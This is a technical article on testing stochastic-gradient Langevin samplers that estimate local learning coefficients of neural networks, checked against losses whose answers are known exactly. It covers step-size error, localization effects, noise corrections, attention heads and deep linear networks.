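# Checking samplers of neural network posteriors against known structure

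## Sampling a neural network's posterior, and why the samples need checking

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a search for weights that make its errors on a dataset small. Training stops at one setting of the weights, but in a large network an enormous number of other settings would fit the data almost equally well. Bayesian statistics describes all of them with a probability distribution over weights, called the posterior. Researchers who want to know what a trained network has learned can draw random samples from the part of the posterior around the trained weights and compute properties of the network from them, such as how many of its weights the data determine.

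The algorithms that draw these samples are approximate, and nobody has proved that they work on neural networks in the way people run them. People trust them mostly because of known-structure tests, which run the sampler on a problem whose answer is already known from another source (such as a loss function simple enough to solve on paper) and compare its output with that answer.

### The posterior and the tempered posterior

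Take a training set of n examples and write Lₙ(w) for the loss at weights w, meaning the average over the examples of −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct output. Before looking at any data, a statistician chooses a prior φ(w), a distribution over the weights that seem plausible in advance. Bayes' rule then makes the posterior density proportional to

φ(w) exp(−n Lₙ(w)).

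The n in the exponent makes this distribution extremely sharp. If two settings of the weights differ in loss by only 0.001 and there are a million examples, the likelihood is e^1000 times higher for the one with the lower loss. To flatten the distribution, researchers multiply the exponent by β, called the inverse temperature because raising the temperature flattens a similar distribution in physics. The result is the tempered posterior, proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβ Lₙ(w)). It equals the ordinary posterior at β = 1 and the prior at β = 0. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) sets β to 1/log n. With a million examples, β is about 0.072, and the same gap in loss gives a ratio of about e^72.

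What matters in practice is the product nβ, about 72,400 in this case. Confusingly, the documentation of the standard software for this work, Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, uses the word "temperature" for this product. (Timaeus is a research organisation that works on interpretability.)

Nobody can compute the posterior of a real network directly, because that takes an integral over all the weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by taking a random walk through weight space that needs only local information about the loss at each step. If the walk is well designed, it spends time in each region in proportion to its probability, so an average along the walk approximates an average over the posterior.

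### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

The usual random walk for neural networks is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. Each step moves the weights a little way downhill on the loss and then adds random noise. Lau and colleagues added a Gaussian pull back toward the trained weights w₀, called localization, because they wanted to study one trained network and its surroundings. The target distribution is then proportional to

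exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²),

and one step of the chain replaces w by

w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε η.

Here ∇L_B is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch of B examples, and η is fresh standard Gaussian noise in every weight. With full gradients and infinitely small steps, the walk would have the right long-run distribution under fairly mild conditions, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) recount in *From Global to Local*. In practice the distribution is only approximately right, and its accuracy depends on half a dozen settings.

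The step size ε scales both the downhill move and the noise, and in Lau and colleagues' experience it matters more than anything else. If it is too small, the chain barely leaves w₀ and the estimates come out too low. If it is too large, the chain becomes unstable, and the estimates come out too high or the numbers overflow. Larger networks tend to need smaller steps. Lau and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks of about a thousand weights and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for networks of ten million or more, with longer chains to compensate.

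The inverse temperature sets how strongly the loss constrains the samples, and γ sets how strongly the localization does. In a direction where the loss is flat, only the localization acts, and the target spreads each weight around its trained value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. At γ = 1, a common choice, the standard deviation is 1, which is large compared with the weights of most big networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports this problem in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. Standard localization let the sampler move each weight by several times its own size, which changed the model's predictions. When the localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the prior, which is the localization itself. The choice of γ also directly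 affects the estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports an experiment on a single trained model in which the estimate changed log-linearly with γ at every step size tried, so two estimates are comparable only if they share the same settings.

A small batch size B reduces the computation per step, but the error in the minibatch gradient adds noise beyond the amount needed to sample the target distribution. If single-example gradients have standard deviation σ around their mean, the variance of this extra noise is ε(nβ)²σ²/(4B) times that of the noise SGLD adds on purpose. With ε = 10⁻⁷, a million examples, B = 500 and σ = 1, this ratio is about a quarter, so the chain runs at a noticeably higher temperature than the nominal one. Minibatches also add noise to the loss measurements, which averages out when estimating the mean loss but inflates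 the variance. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured the variance of the loss along the chain and, in one set of small image classifiers, attributed 77.5% of the raw variance partway through training to this noise.

The remaining settings are the chain length and the burn-in, the early steps that researchers discard because the chain hasn't yet reached its typical distance from w₀. Practice varies a lot. Lau and colleagues ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps in their main accuracy test and kept only the last tenth. The defaults in Timaeus' package are ten chains of 100 draws with no burn-in, a combination that triggers one of the package's listed warnings.

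### The local learning coefficient

The number that people most often compute from these samples is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Take a minimum w₀ of the true loss (the average over all possible data, rather than just the training set), and let V(δ) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum. As δ shrinks to zero,

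V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant.

Lau and colleagues give two examples. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is within δ of its minimum is a disc of area πδ, so λ = 1, which is half the number of parameters. Every non-degenerate minimum likewise has λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is only 1/4, so when δ is small the region within δ of the minimum loss is far larger. In the simple case where the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, λ is the sum of their contributions. A direction in which the loss rises like a parabola contributes 1/2, one in which it rises like a fourth power contributes 1/4, and one in which it stays constant contributes 0. When m = 1, specifying the acceptable weights takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance δ is halved.

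To estimate λ, one averages the loss over the samples and compares it with the loss at the trained weights:

estimate of λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − Lₙ(w₀)).

The volume law explains why an average loss measures the volume exponent λ. With m = 1, the volume of weights whose excess loss lies near s is proportional to s^(λ−1), and the tempered posterior multiplies this volume by exp(−nβs). So nβs follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean is λ.

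Ji and colleagues give the corresponding formula for a purely quadratic loss with localization. A direction with curvature h adds

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. That is close to 1/2 when the data constrain the direction much more tightly than the localization does, and close to 0 when they don't. Summed over all directions, this is half of what David MacKay in 1992 called the effective number of well-determined parameters. So twice the LLC estimate is, roughly, a count of the parameters that the data pin down. The formula also makes it plain that the count depends on nβ and γ, whereas the true λ depends on neither.

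All of this assumes that w₀ is a minimum. In the middle of training it usually isn't, and the chain can then reach lower loss by moving downhill. Cai works out the extreme case of a linear loss with gradient g. The estimate is then −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, a negative number of parameters whose size depends on the localization.

### What the estimates are for

Interpretability researchers try to find out which computations a trained network performs. Usually they identify the components responsible for some behavior, alter or remove them, and observe the effect. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers do this by hand, one task and one saved stage of training at a time, but can compute an LLC automatically for every component at every stage. But a change in the LLC doesn't show which computation changed.

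The LLC's main attraction for AI safety is monitoring. The loss is an average over a huge number of subtasks, so a network could acquire a new capability without much change in its loss. Researchers hope that the LLC will show when and where this happens, and there is some evidence from small systems that it can. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a simple grid. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, later headed for the top-left region where the cheese often lay, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each transition, its regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) dropped sharply and the LLC estimate rose.

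Posterior samples also have uses beyond monitoring. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes an attempt to remove biases from reward models, the networks that score answers when developers train a chatbot. The method relies on susceptibilities, which measure how posterior averages respond to small changes in the data. The paper estimates them from SGLD samples of Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. Sampling errors could therefore carry over into the training of another system.

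For real models, there is normally no known true value to compare an estimate with. When Lau and colleagues estimated LLCs for an image classifier, they said they couldn't calibrate the numbers, and they relied on comparisons between runs with the same sampler settings. That is reasonable, but it only works if the sampler's errors are about the same in every run.

### Why the convergence proofs don't apply

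Many papers prove that Langevin samplers converge to their target distribution. Most of these proofs assume that the gradient of the log-density is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved, and so grows at most linearly. A quadratic log-density satisfies this assumption, but a quartic one doesn't, because its gradient is cubic.

The simplest example has a single weight, with loss K(w) = w⁴. Leave out the localization and the noise for a moment. The gradient is 4w³, so one update turns w into

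w − 2εnβ w³ = w (1 − 2εnβ w²).

When w is small, the bracket is slightly below 1 and the weight moves a little toward zero. Once w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), the bracket is below −1, and the step overshoots zero and lands farther away on the other side. The gradient is steeper there, so the next step overshoots by more. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and nβ = 72,400, this threshold is |w| ≈ 11.75. A chain that starts at 12 goes to −13.0, then to 18.9, −78.8, about 7,000, and about minus five billion.

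A small enough step is safe everywhere on a parabola, but no step size is safe everywhere on w⁴, because reducing ε only moves the region where the chain diverges farther from zero. Gaussian noise can in principle move the chain any distance, so a chain that runs forever will eventually land in that region and diverge. The localization doesn't prevent this, because it pulls toward zero, the same direction as the step that overshoots, and so brings the edge of that region slightly closer to zero.

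Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that Roberts and Tweedie noticed the problem in 1996 for certain polynomial densities, and that a 2011 theorem of Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden implies that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland then prove that the loss of a deep linear network (a network without nonlinearities, whose LLC is known exactly) is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, where N is the number of layers, so the standard assumptions fail with two or more layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have the same difficulty because stacking layers makes the gradient polynomial in the weights, as Lytras, Makras and Sabanis (2026) note in *The Tamed Subgradient Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm beyond Convexity*.

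This may not matter in practice for the w⁴ example. The target distribution keeps w within a few hundredths of zero, far from the limit of 11.75, and a chain of 50,000 steps has essentially no chance of reaching that limit. Real networks are less safe, because the steepness in one direction can depend on the position in another. With the loss u²v², the weight v can move freely along the valley where u = 0, and the walls of the valley steepen as v² grows. Once v² passes 2/(εnβ), steps in u become unstable. Localization helps in this case because it keeps v from moving that far. However, the negative theorems concern infinite runs over all of weight space, while people need a theorem about finite runs near one point, which does not exist for the samplers in use.

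Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies continuous-time Langevin dynamics near degenerate minima and notes that the process never blows up, so the sampler's explosions come from its finite step size. He also finds a strong pull from less degenerate points toward more degenerate ones, though no one has yet proved that the process converges to the limit he describes. This pull could matter for LLC estimates, because their theory assumes that no minimum near w₀ is more degenerate than w₀ itself.

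Another approach is to change the algorithm. "Tamed" samplers shrink the gradient when it gets too large, and *kTULA* (Lytras, Sabanis and Zhang, 2025) proves convergence for one of them under some conditions on the target. The guarantee for the 2026 algorithm of Lytras, Makras and Sabanis covers the regularized training loss of a small GPT-2-style model, but its constants generally grow exponentially with the inverse temperature. LLC estimation uses inverse temperatures in the tens of thousands, where such a bound is no use for deciding how long to run a chain. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) proves that the training loss converges for ordinary finite-width networks, but a chain can reach low loss without sampling the low-loss region in the right proportions.

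The statistical theory also has a gap. Watanabe proved that an estimator of this form is unbiased in the limit of infinite data when β is proportional to 1/log n and the weights are confined to a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull doesn't confine them to one. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localized version still gives the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and leave those conditions for later work. Hitchcock and Hoogland list why local sampling works in practice as an open problem, and suspect that the explanation depends on which region a chain effectively covers.

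### Diagnostics, and what they miss

Without theorems, practitioners inspect the chain itself, most often with a loss trace, which plots the loss against the step number. The loss should climb from its starting value and then level off. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) judged its settings mainly by looking at these plots. Lau and colleagues recommend the same and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

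They also suggest computing an acceptance probability borrowed from a related algorithm, MALA, which measures how much error the finite step size introduces. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. (Their guide tells readers to increase the step size when acceptance is low. This must be a slip, since larger steps cause more error.)

Two further diagnostics, R-hat and effective sample size, come from general MCMC practice. R-hat compares several independent chains by taking the square root of the ratio of the variance estimated from all the chains together to the average variance within each chain. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree, and common cutoffs are 1.1 or, more strictly, 1.01. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average as precisely as the sampler's correlated draws do.

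All of these measure whether the chain is stable and consistent with itself, and a chain can be both while it is far from its target. A simple example is a quadratic loss with 2,000 directions, 1,000 of them steep (curvature 1) and 1,000 shallow (curvature 0.0001). The sampler uses settings that Lau and colleagues chose for networks of about 100,000 weights, namely ε = 10⁻⁷, γ = 1, a million examples and 50,000 steps with the last tenth kept, except that the gradients are exact. By the formula above, the steep directions should contribute 500 to the estimate and the shallow ones 439, for a total of 939.

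The steep directions settle within about a thousand steps. The shallow ones need more than a million, and are only 4% of the way there by the end of the run. As a result, the estimate is about 518, when the true value is 939. Yet the loss trace (in units of nβ) looks flat, because it rises by less than 2 over the part of the run used for the estimate, while fluctuating by about 22. All the chains start at w₀ and lag by the same amount, so they agree with each other, and R-hat is around 1.03. Ten chains together have an effective sample size of about 180, which gives the average a standard error of about 2, so a researcher would report 518 ± 2. The acceptance probability would be near 1, which is at least a hint that a larger step was possible.

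When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated LLCs for parts of a small language model with the step size set too high, one variant of SGLD failed obviously, returning invalid numbers. But plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates with no clear sign of a problem.

### Three questions for a check

A comparison with a known answer can establish different things depending on which answer is used. Cai distinguishes four quantities: the number the code computes, the value it would have along the same path without measurement noise, the average over the target distribution, and the theoretical LLC. For most purposes three questions are enough, and the example with 2,000 directions gives a different number for each.

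The code may contain a mistake. In that example, correct code should return about 518, because for a quadratic loss one can calculate what the chain does at every step, including how far it lags. Suppose a programmer uses noise of variance 2ε where the formula has ε, an easy mistake because papers define the step size in different ways. Every squared displacement then doubles and the code returns about 1,036, but the loss trace would look normal.

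Comparing the chain's average with 939, the exact average over the localized tempered posterior, tests whether the chain reaches its target distribution. Correct code fails this test, and the remedy is a longer chain or a better sampler.

Even a perfectly sampled estimate may not reflect the structure of interest. The true LLC of this loss is 1,000, half the number of directions, but a perfect sampler would return 939 at these settings because the localization partly restricts movement along the shallow directions. On a real network, a researcher may want to know whether some mechanism has formed, and even an exact LLC might be a poor guide to that.

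The questions are worth keeping apart because errors can cancel. On chains that are far too short, the faulty code in this example gives 1,036 and the correct code gives 518. The faulty result is within 4% of the true LLC, so anyone who checked only against the theoretical value would have kept the bug.

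## Loss functions whose answer can be worked out by hand

If a loss is simple enough to solve by hand, one can calculate the true LLC, the exact average over the localized target, and, in a few cases, the average that a chain with a given step size converges to. One can then use these values to trace each error to its source.

### One weight

Take a single weight w with loss w^(2k), where k is a whole number, and leave out the localization. The tempered posterior is proportional to exp(−nβ w^(2k)). The function w exp(−nβ w^(2k)) vanishes at both ends of the line, so its derivative integrates to zero. Working out that derivative gives

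1 − 2k × nβ × (average of w^(2k)) = 0,

and so the estimator, nβ times the average loss, is exactly 1/(2k). That is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. The true LLC has the same value, because the weights with loss below δ fill an interval of length 2δ^(1/(2k)). The result holds at every inverse temperature, so if a sampler returns something else for w⁴, the choice of β is not to blame.

Losses this flat can come from real statistical models. Lau and colleagues describe a regression model with one weight w between 0 and 1, whose prediction is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are fixed functions. If f₁ generated the data, the best weight is 1 and the LLC is 1/2. If f₂ generated the data, the best weight is 0, the loss grows as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16, even if f₂ is a random lookup table and f₁ is the identity. So the LLC measures how precisely this particular model's weights must be set, and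 a complicated function can have a low LLC.

### Step size

For the loss w², one full-gradient step of the chain replaces w by (1 − εnβ)w + √ε η. Once the chain has settled, its variance v no longer changes from step to step, so v = (1 − εnβ)²v + ε. Solving for v and multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of

½ × 1 / (1 − εnβ/2).

At εnβ = 0.2 this is 0.556, which is 11% too high, and it grows without limit as εnβ approaches 2. For a parabola with curvature h, the result is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − εnβh/4).

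Cai tested this prediction at nβ = 10,000 with chains of 100,000 steps. At εnβ = 0.2, the average over five runs was 0.5549 ± 0.0040, where the formula gives 0.5556. Halving the step gave 0.5275 ± 0.0061, where the formula gives 0.5263. Correct code should therefore return these values at these step sizes, not 0.5.

In a network, the inflation is largest in the steepest directions. With the settings from the 2,000-direction example (ε = 10⁻⁷, nβ = 72,400), it is 0.2% at a curvature of 1 and 11% at a curvature of about 55.

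### A loss with multiplicity 2

The loss u²v² is zero along both axes, which form two valleys that cross at the origin. Within the square where u and v lie between −1 and 1, the area with loss below δ is 4√δ (1 − ½ log δ). The power of δ is 1/2 and the logarithm appears to the first power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

The logarithm makes the estimate too low at any realistic inverse temperature. For large nβ, the integral that normalizes the tempered posterior is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ) (log nβ)^(m−1). The average loss is minus the derivative of its logarithm with respect to nβ, so to leading order the estimate is

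λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ).

For u²v² at nβ = 10,000 this is 0.39 instead of 0.5. It is only a rough value, because constants inside the logarithm still matter at this size. Cai solved the problem exactly with the localization included. When the localization is centred on the origin and nβ/γ² is large, the estimate is close to

½ − 1 / (log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577).

This is about 0.43 at nβ = 10,000 and γ = 0.25. Bringing it within 1% of 0.5 at the same γ would require nβ to exceed 10⁸⁴.

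Applying the integration trick from the one-weight case to u gives 2 × (estimate) + γ × (average of u²) = 1, so the estimate falls short of 1/2 by half the localization term, γ × (average of u²). This term is not negligible because u can move a long way along the valley where v = 0.

Cai's chains returned 0.398 ± 0.042 for this loss, not far from the exact 0.43. With steps ten times larger, which Cai classes as severely unstable, the average was 0.52. That is closer to the true LLC only because two errors roughly cancel.

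Cai also varied the localization width, 1/√γ, and found that the average loss gave estimates between 0.387 and 0.397 for every width from 1 to 50. Cai treats this as a useful sign of robustness, though not as proof that the width makes no difference. But under the exact formula, the target rises from about 0.41 to 0.46 over this range. The estimates probably stayed flat because the chains were too short. With Cai's step size, a free random walk spreads a distance of only about 1 over 100,000 steps, so a much wider localization hardly affects where the chain goes. When an estimate doesn't respond to a setting, the chain may not have moved far enough for the setting to matter.

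### Localization

For a quadratic loss, Ji and colleagues' formula gives the exact effect of localization, one direction at a time. Here is what a perfect sampler would return at nβ = 10,000 for a loss with three directions of different curvature h, whose true LLC is 1.5:

| γ | h = 1 | h = 0.001 | h = 0.00001 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 1.454 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 1.000 |
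| 100 | 0.495 | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| 10,000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.251 |

As the localization tightens, the shallow directions stop contributing to the LLC estimate before the steep ones do. A reader could easily mistake the result of 1.000 at γ = 1 for the exact LLC of a loss with two parabolic directions and one flat one.

Tight localization causes a different error if its centre is not a minimum. Cai centred the localization for u²v² at (0.2, 0.2), where nβ times the loss is 16. At a width of 0.05 the chain couldn't reach the minima, and the estimate rose to 1.73. That estimate uses the known minimum loss of zero. The usual estimator subtracts the loss at the centre instead, and would have returned about −14.

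### Noise in the measured loss

Averaging the loss removes minibatch noise but not an error in the baseline. At nβ = 10,000, a baseline error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 10. Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the full dataset, which solves the problem when w₀ is a minimum. In the middle of training, w₀ is not a minimum, and nobody knows the right baseline.

In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an estimator that needs no baseline. When m = 1, the gamma distribution behind the usual estimator has mean and variance both equal to λ, so one can estimate λ as (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change this estimate. But measurement noise is a serious problem for this estimator. If each reading has noise of standard deviation σ and one averages N readings at every point of the chain, the noise adds (nβ)²σ²/N to the estimate.

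Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), measures the loss N times at the same weights, on independent batches. These readings differ only because of noise, so SIVE divides their variance by N and subtracts the result from the variance along the chain. Cai proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased for the path the chain actually took, whether or not the chain has converged, provided that the readings are not used to steer the chain. To test SIVE, Cai added a hidden constant and noise with σ = 0.002 to the two toy losses and took 64 readings at each point. The noise should then contribute 10⁸ × 0.002² / 64 = 6.25.

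| Method | w²: result | w²: expected | u²v²: result | u²v²: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, true minimum known | 0.528 ± 0.006 | 0.526 | 0.398 ± 0.042 | 0.430 |
| Mean loss above the lowest reading | 11.02 ± 0.45 | | 10.98 ± 0.31 | |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.80 | 6.68 ± 0.09 | 6.67 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.576 ± 0.036 | 0.554 | 0.431 ± 0.096 | 0.425 |

The expected values for w² include the step-size error, which is larger for the variance than for the mean. Those for u²v² leave it out, because the equations for that chain don't close and nobody has a formula. The baseline in the row with 11.02 was the lowest of about 70,000 noisy readings. It was about 0.001 below the true minimum, and multiplying that gap by 10,000 added about 10 to the result.

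The correction needs a fair number of readings per point. With two instead of 64, the result for u²v² was 1.83 ± 1.20, partly because Cai set negative estimates to zero.

Cai then applied the method to five small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The corrected variance fell by 86–88%, reached its minimum after 37 to 49 passes through the data, and then rose by 28–39% by pass 100. The uncorrected variance fell between passes 40 and 100 in every network, so noise had hidden this rise. Cai repeated the comparison at four localization widths, and the late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and width.

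There is no known answer for these networks, and the rise may have little to do with degeneracy. A sloping loss with no curvature has a corrected variance of (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, where g is the gradient, so part of the signal could come from the slope that remains when training is unfinished. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, the late rise remained in only three of the 20 combinations. Cai therefore presents the quantity as a diagnostic tied to a chosen width, not as an LLC. The toy losses show that subtracting the noise works, but not what the remaining variance means in a network.

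### Two minima in one loss

In the first version of their paper, Lau and colleagues ran their own low-dimensional check of whether LLC estimates can distinguish between minima. The loss is (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, which is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin. It rises quadratically across the line and stays flat along it, so the LLC there is 1/2. Near the origin, the loss grows as the eighth power of the distance, so the points with loss below δ form a disc with an area of about πδ^(1/4), and the LLC is 1/4. On average, the estimates were correctly lower at the origin than at the point on the line.

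Getting the order right is a weaker result than matching the values, since an error that raised both estimates by 11% would leave the order unchanged. It still matters in practice because people mostly compare LLCs with each other. The example also shows why the chain has to stay local. The lowest pass between the origin and the line is at w₁ = 0.8, where the loss is only 0.0067. If nβ is a few hundred, a chain that starts at the origin can cross this pass and return a mixture of the two answers, but this almost never happens at an nβ of 10,000.

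### Where exact answers come from

The general method for finding an exact LLC is called resolution of singularities. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables always exist which turn the loss near a minimum into a plain product of powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The change of variables also multiplies the volume element by a product of powers u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). The LLC is then the smallest of the ratios

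(h_j + 1) / (2k_j),

and the multiplicity is the number of coordinates that share this smallest value. (If the resolution needs several coordinate patches, one takes the smallest ratio over all of them, and the largest count.) The loss u²v² is already a product of powers, with a ratio of 1/2 for both coordinates, hence λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For w₁² + w₂², polar coordinates do the job. The loss becomes r², the volume element gains a factor r, and the ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

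Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one is usually impractical, so exact values are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists the models for which dedicated work has produced them, including mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, three-layer perceptrons, factor analysis and deep linear networks, whose formula Miki Aoyagi derived.

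*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* adds LLC formulas for networks with one hidden layer and a squaring activation. In the generic case, a network with H hidden neurons, d inputs and p outputs has an LLC of H(d + p − 1)/2, up to a ceiling. Each neuron has d + p weights but loses one degree of freedom, because scaling its input weights up and its output weights down can leave the network's output unchanged. The paper presents these as the first closed formulas for networks with nonlinear activations, which seems to conflict with the 2005 result on three-layer perceptrons in the other list.

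### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm for losses with two parameters that always terminates with the exact value. It works on polynomials with rational coefficients, and on any loss that stays between two constant multiples of such a polynomial near the minimum.

The algorithm plots each term xᵃyᵇ of the polynomial as the point (a, b) and draws the Newton polygon, which is the boundary of the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal crosses this boundary at (D, D), the LLC is 1/D, provided that no root of the polynomials along the edges has a multiplicity above D.

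The rule doesn't apply directly to one of their examples, which reduces to (x + y)² + 2x⁴ + y⁴. The exponents of its lowest terms, x² + 2xy + y², lie on a line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which the diagonal crosses at (1, 1). The rule would give an LLC of 1, which is wrong because (x + y)² has a double root and D is only 1. Substituting z = x + y leaves z² + 3x⁴ plus terms that don't affect the boundary. The diagonal then crosses the boundary at (4/3, 4/3), so the LLC is 3/4. This agrees with adding 1/2 for the quadratic direction and 1/4 for the quartic one.

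Some polynomials need many substitutions of this kind, and for a few the older method never stops. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove an upper bound on how many are needed, and show how to find the answer if the condition still fails after that many.

They then compared exact values with SGLD estimates for small networks that square their activations and use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix, built from two parameters, in every layer.

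| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | −9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | −38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | −64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | −72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | −75.2% |

Third-power and fourth-power activations gave the same pattern, and the sampler returned invalid numbers for the largest networks. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that they used the same settings throughout (ε = 10⁻⁵, γ = 1, five chains of 10,000 steps) and that such estimates are sensitive to the settings.

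A rough calculation suggests that the chains needed to be much longer to reach the edge of the flat region. With these settings, a random walk on a completely flat loss would spread by about 0.32 in each direction by the end of the run. In the five-layer network the loss grows roughly as the 62nd power of the distance from the minimum, and 0.32⁶² is around 10⁻³¹, so the loss was effectively zero most of the time. The localization must also have lowered the estimates. For a single weight with loss w⁶², γ = 1 and nβ = 10,000, even a perfect sampler would give an estimate about a fifth too low. The estimates in the table therefore reflect both a sampling failure and a difference between the localized target and the true LLC. Separating the two would require the exact localized average, which is easy to compute by numerical integration for two parameters.

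The restriction to two parameters is severe, but the algorithm could still be useful for larger models. Researchers sometimes freeze most of a network's weights and estimate the LLC of the rest. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest freezing all but two, which would give an exact reference value whenever the loss, as a function of those two weights, is equivalent to a polynomial.

### The query and key matrices of attention

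*Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) derives exact values for the attention head, a component of real transformers. Two matrices, the query matrix A and the key matrix B, determine which parts of the input the head combines. Each has d rows and k columns, with k no larger than d. Only the product ABᵀ affects the result, so multiplying A by any invertible k × k matrix and adjusting B to compensate changes nothing. The data come from a "teacher", a head of the same form whose product has rank r.

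If r = k, the only degeneracy is this freedom, which accounts for k² flat directions, and the LLC is (2dk − k²)/2. If r is smaller, some directions are neither flat nor parabolic, and

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [(d − r)(k − r) − ⌊(k − r)²/4⌋]/2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The multiplicity is 2 when k − r is odd and 1 otherwise. In the smallest case, d = k = 1 and r = 0, each matrix is a single number and the loss behaves like u²v². The formula correctly gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

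These values would make a demanding test because they distinguish the LLC from simpler counts. With d = 4 and k = 2, there are 16 weights, and the LLC is 6, 5 and 3.5 for teachers of rank 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Half the number of weights is always 8, while half the number of parabolic directions is 6, 3.5 and 0. A sampler that measured only curvature would pass at rank 2 and fail badly at ranks 1 and 0. At rank 1 the multiplicity is 2, so even a perfect estimate at nβ = 10,000 should be around 0.1 too low.

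The formula assumes that the data vary enough for every change in ABᵀ to alter the attention pattern. For r < k, it applies only at weights where the unused columns of both matrices are zero, or at weights related to these by the same k × k freedom. Varadarajan and colleagues did not calculate the LLC at other weights with the same product. They haven't yet tested a sampler against their values, and they leave trials of SGLD, MALA and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (an MCMC method that gives the walk momentum) for future work.

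## Deep linear networks with known learning coefficients

The losses with exact solutions so far have only a few weights, and a sampler that works on two weights can fail on a million. Deep linear networks partly solve this problem because they can have any depth and size, and a formula gives the smallest LLC among their optimal weights. Researchers have used them to check estimates in networks with up to 100 million weights.

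### A matrix product with spare weights

A deep linear network multiplies its input x by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear function in between. With N layers, the output is

W_N ⋯ W₂ W₁ x.

The widths d₀, d₁, …, d_N are the sizes of the input, the hidden layers and the output, and Wᵢ has dᵢ rows and dᵢ₋₁ columns. The target is also a matrix, B. The loss is the average squared distance between the network's output and Bx, plus a constant for any noise in the data.

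The network computes a single matrix product, so adding layers doesn't let it express anything new, but it does change the set of optimal weights. With one layer, the only optimum is W₁ = B, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction. With two layers, we can multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix and adjust W₂ to compensate, as with the query and key matrices, so the optimal weights form a continuous set.

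The optimal weights have more freedom if B has low rank, meaning that its outputs span only a few independent directions. The network then has to discard some of its input, and it can do so in any layer or in several. If W₁ removes a direction, what W₂ would have done with it doesn't matter. This gives several families of optimal weights, which cross each other. The smallest example is a network with two layers of width 1 that learns to output zero. Its loss is u²v², and the two valleys, u = 0 and v = 0, correspond to the two layers that can discard the input.

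### Aoyagi's formula

Miki Aoyagi published the formula for the smallest LLC in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates it and adds the case where each layer also has a constant vector, which raises the LLC by half the number of outputs.

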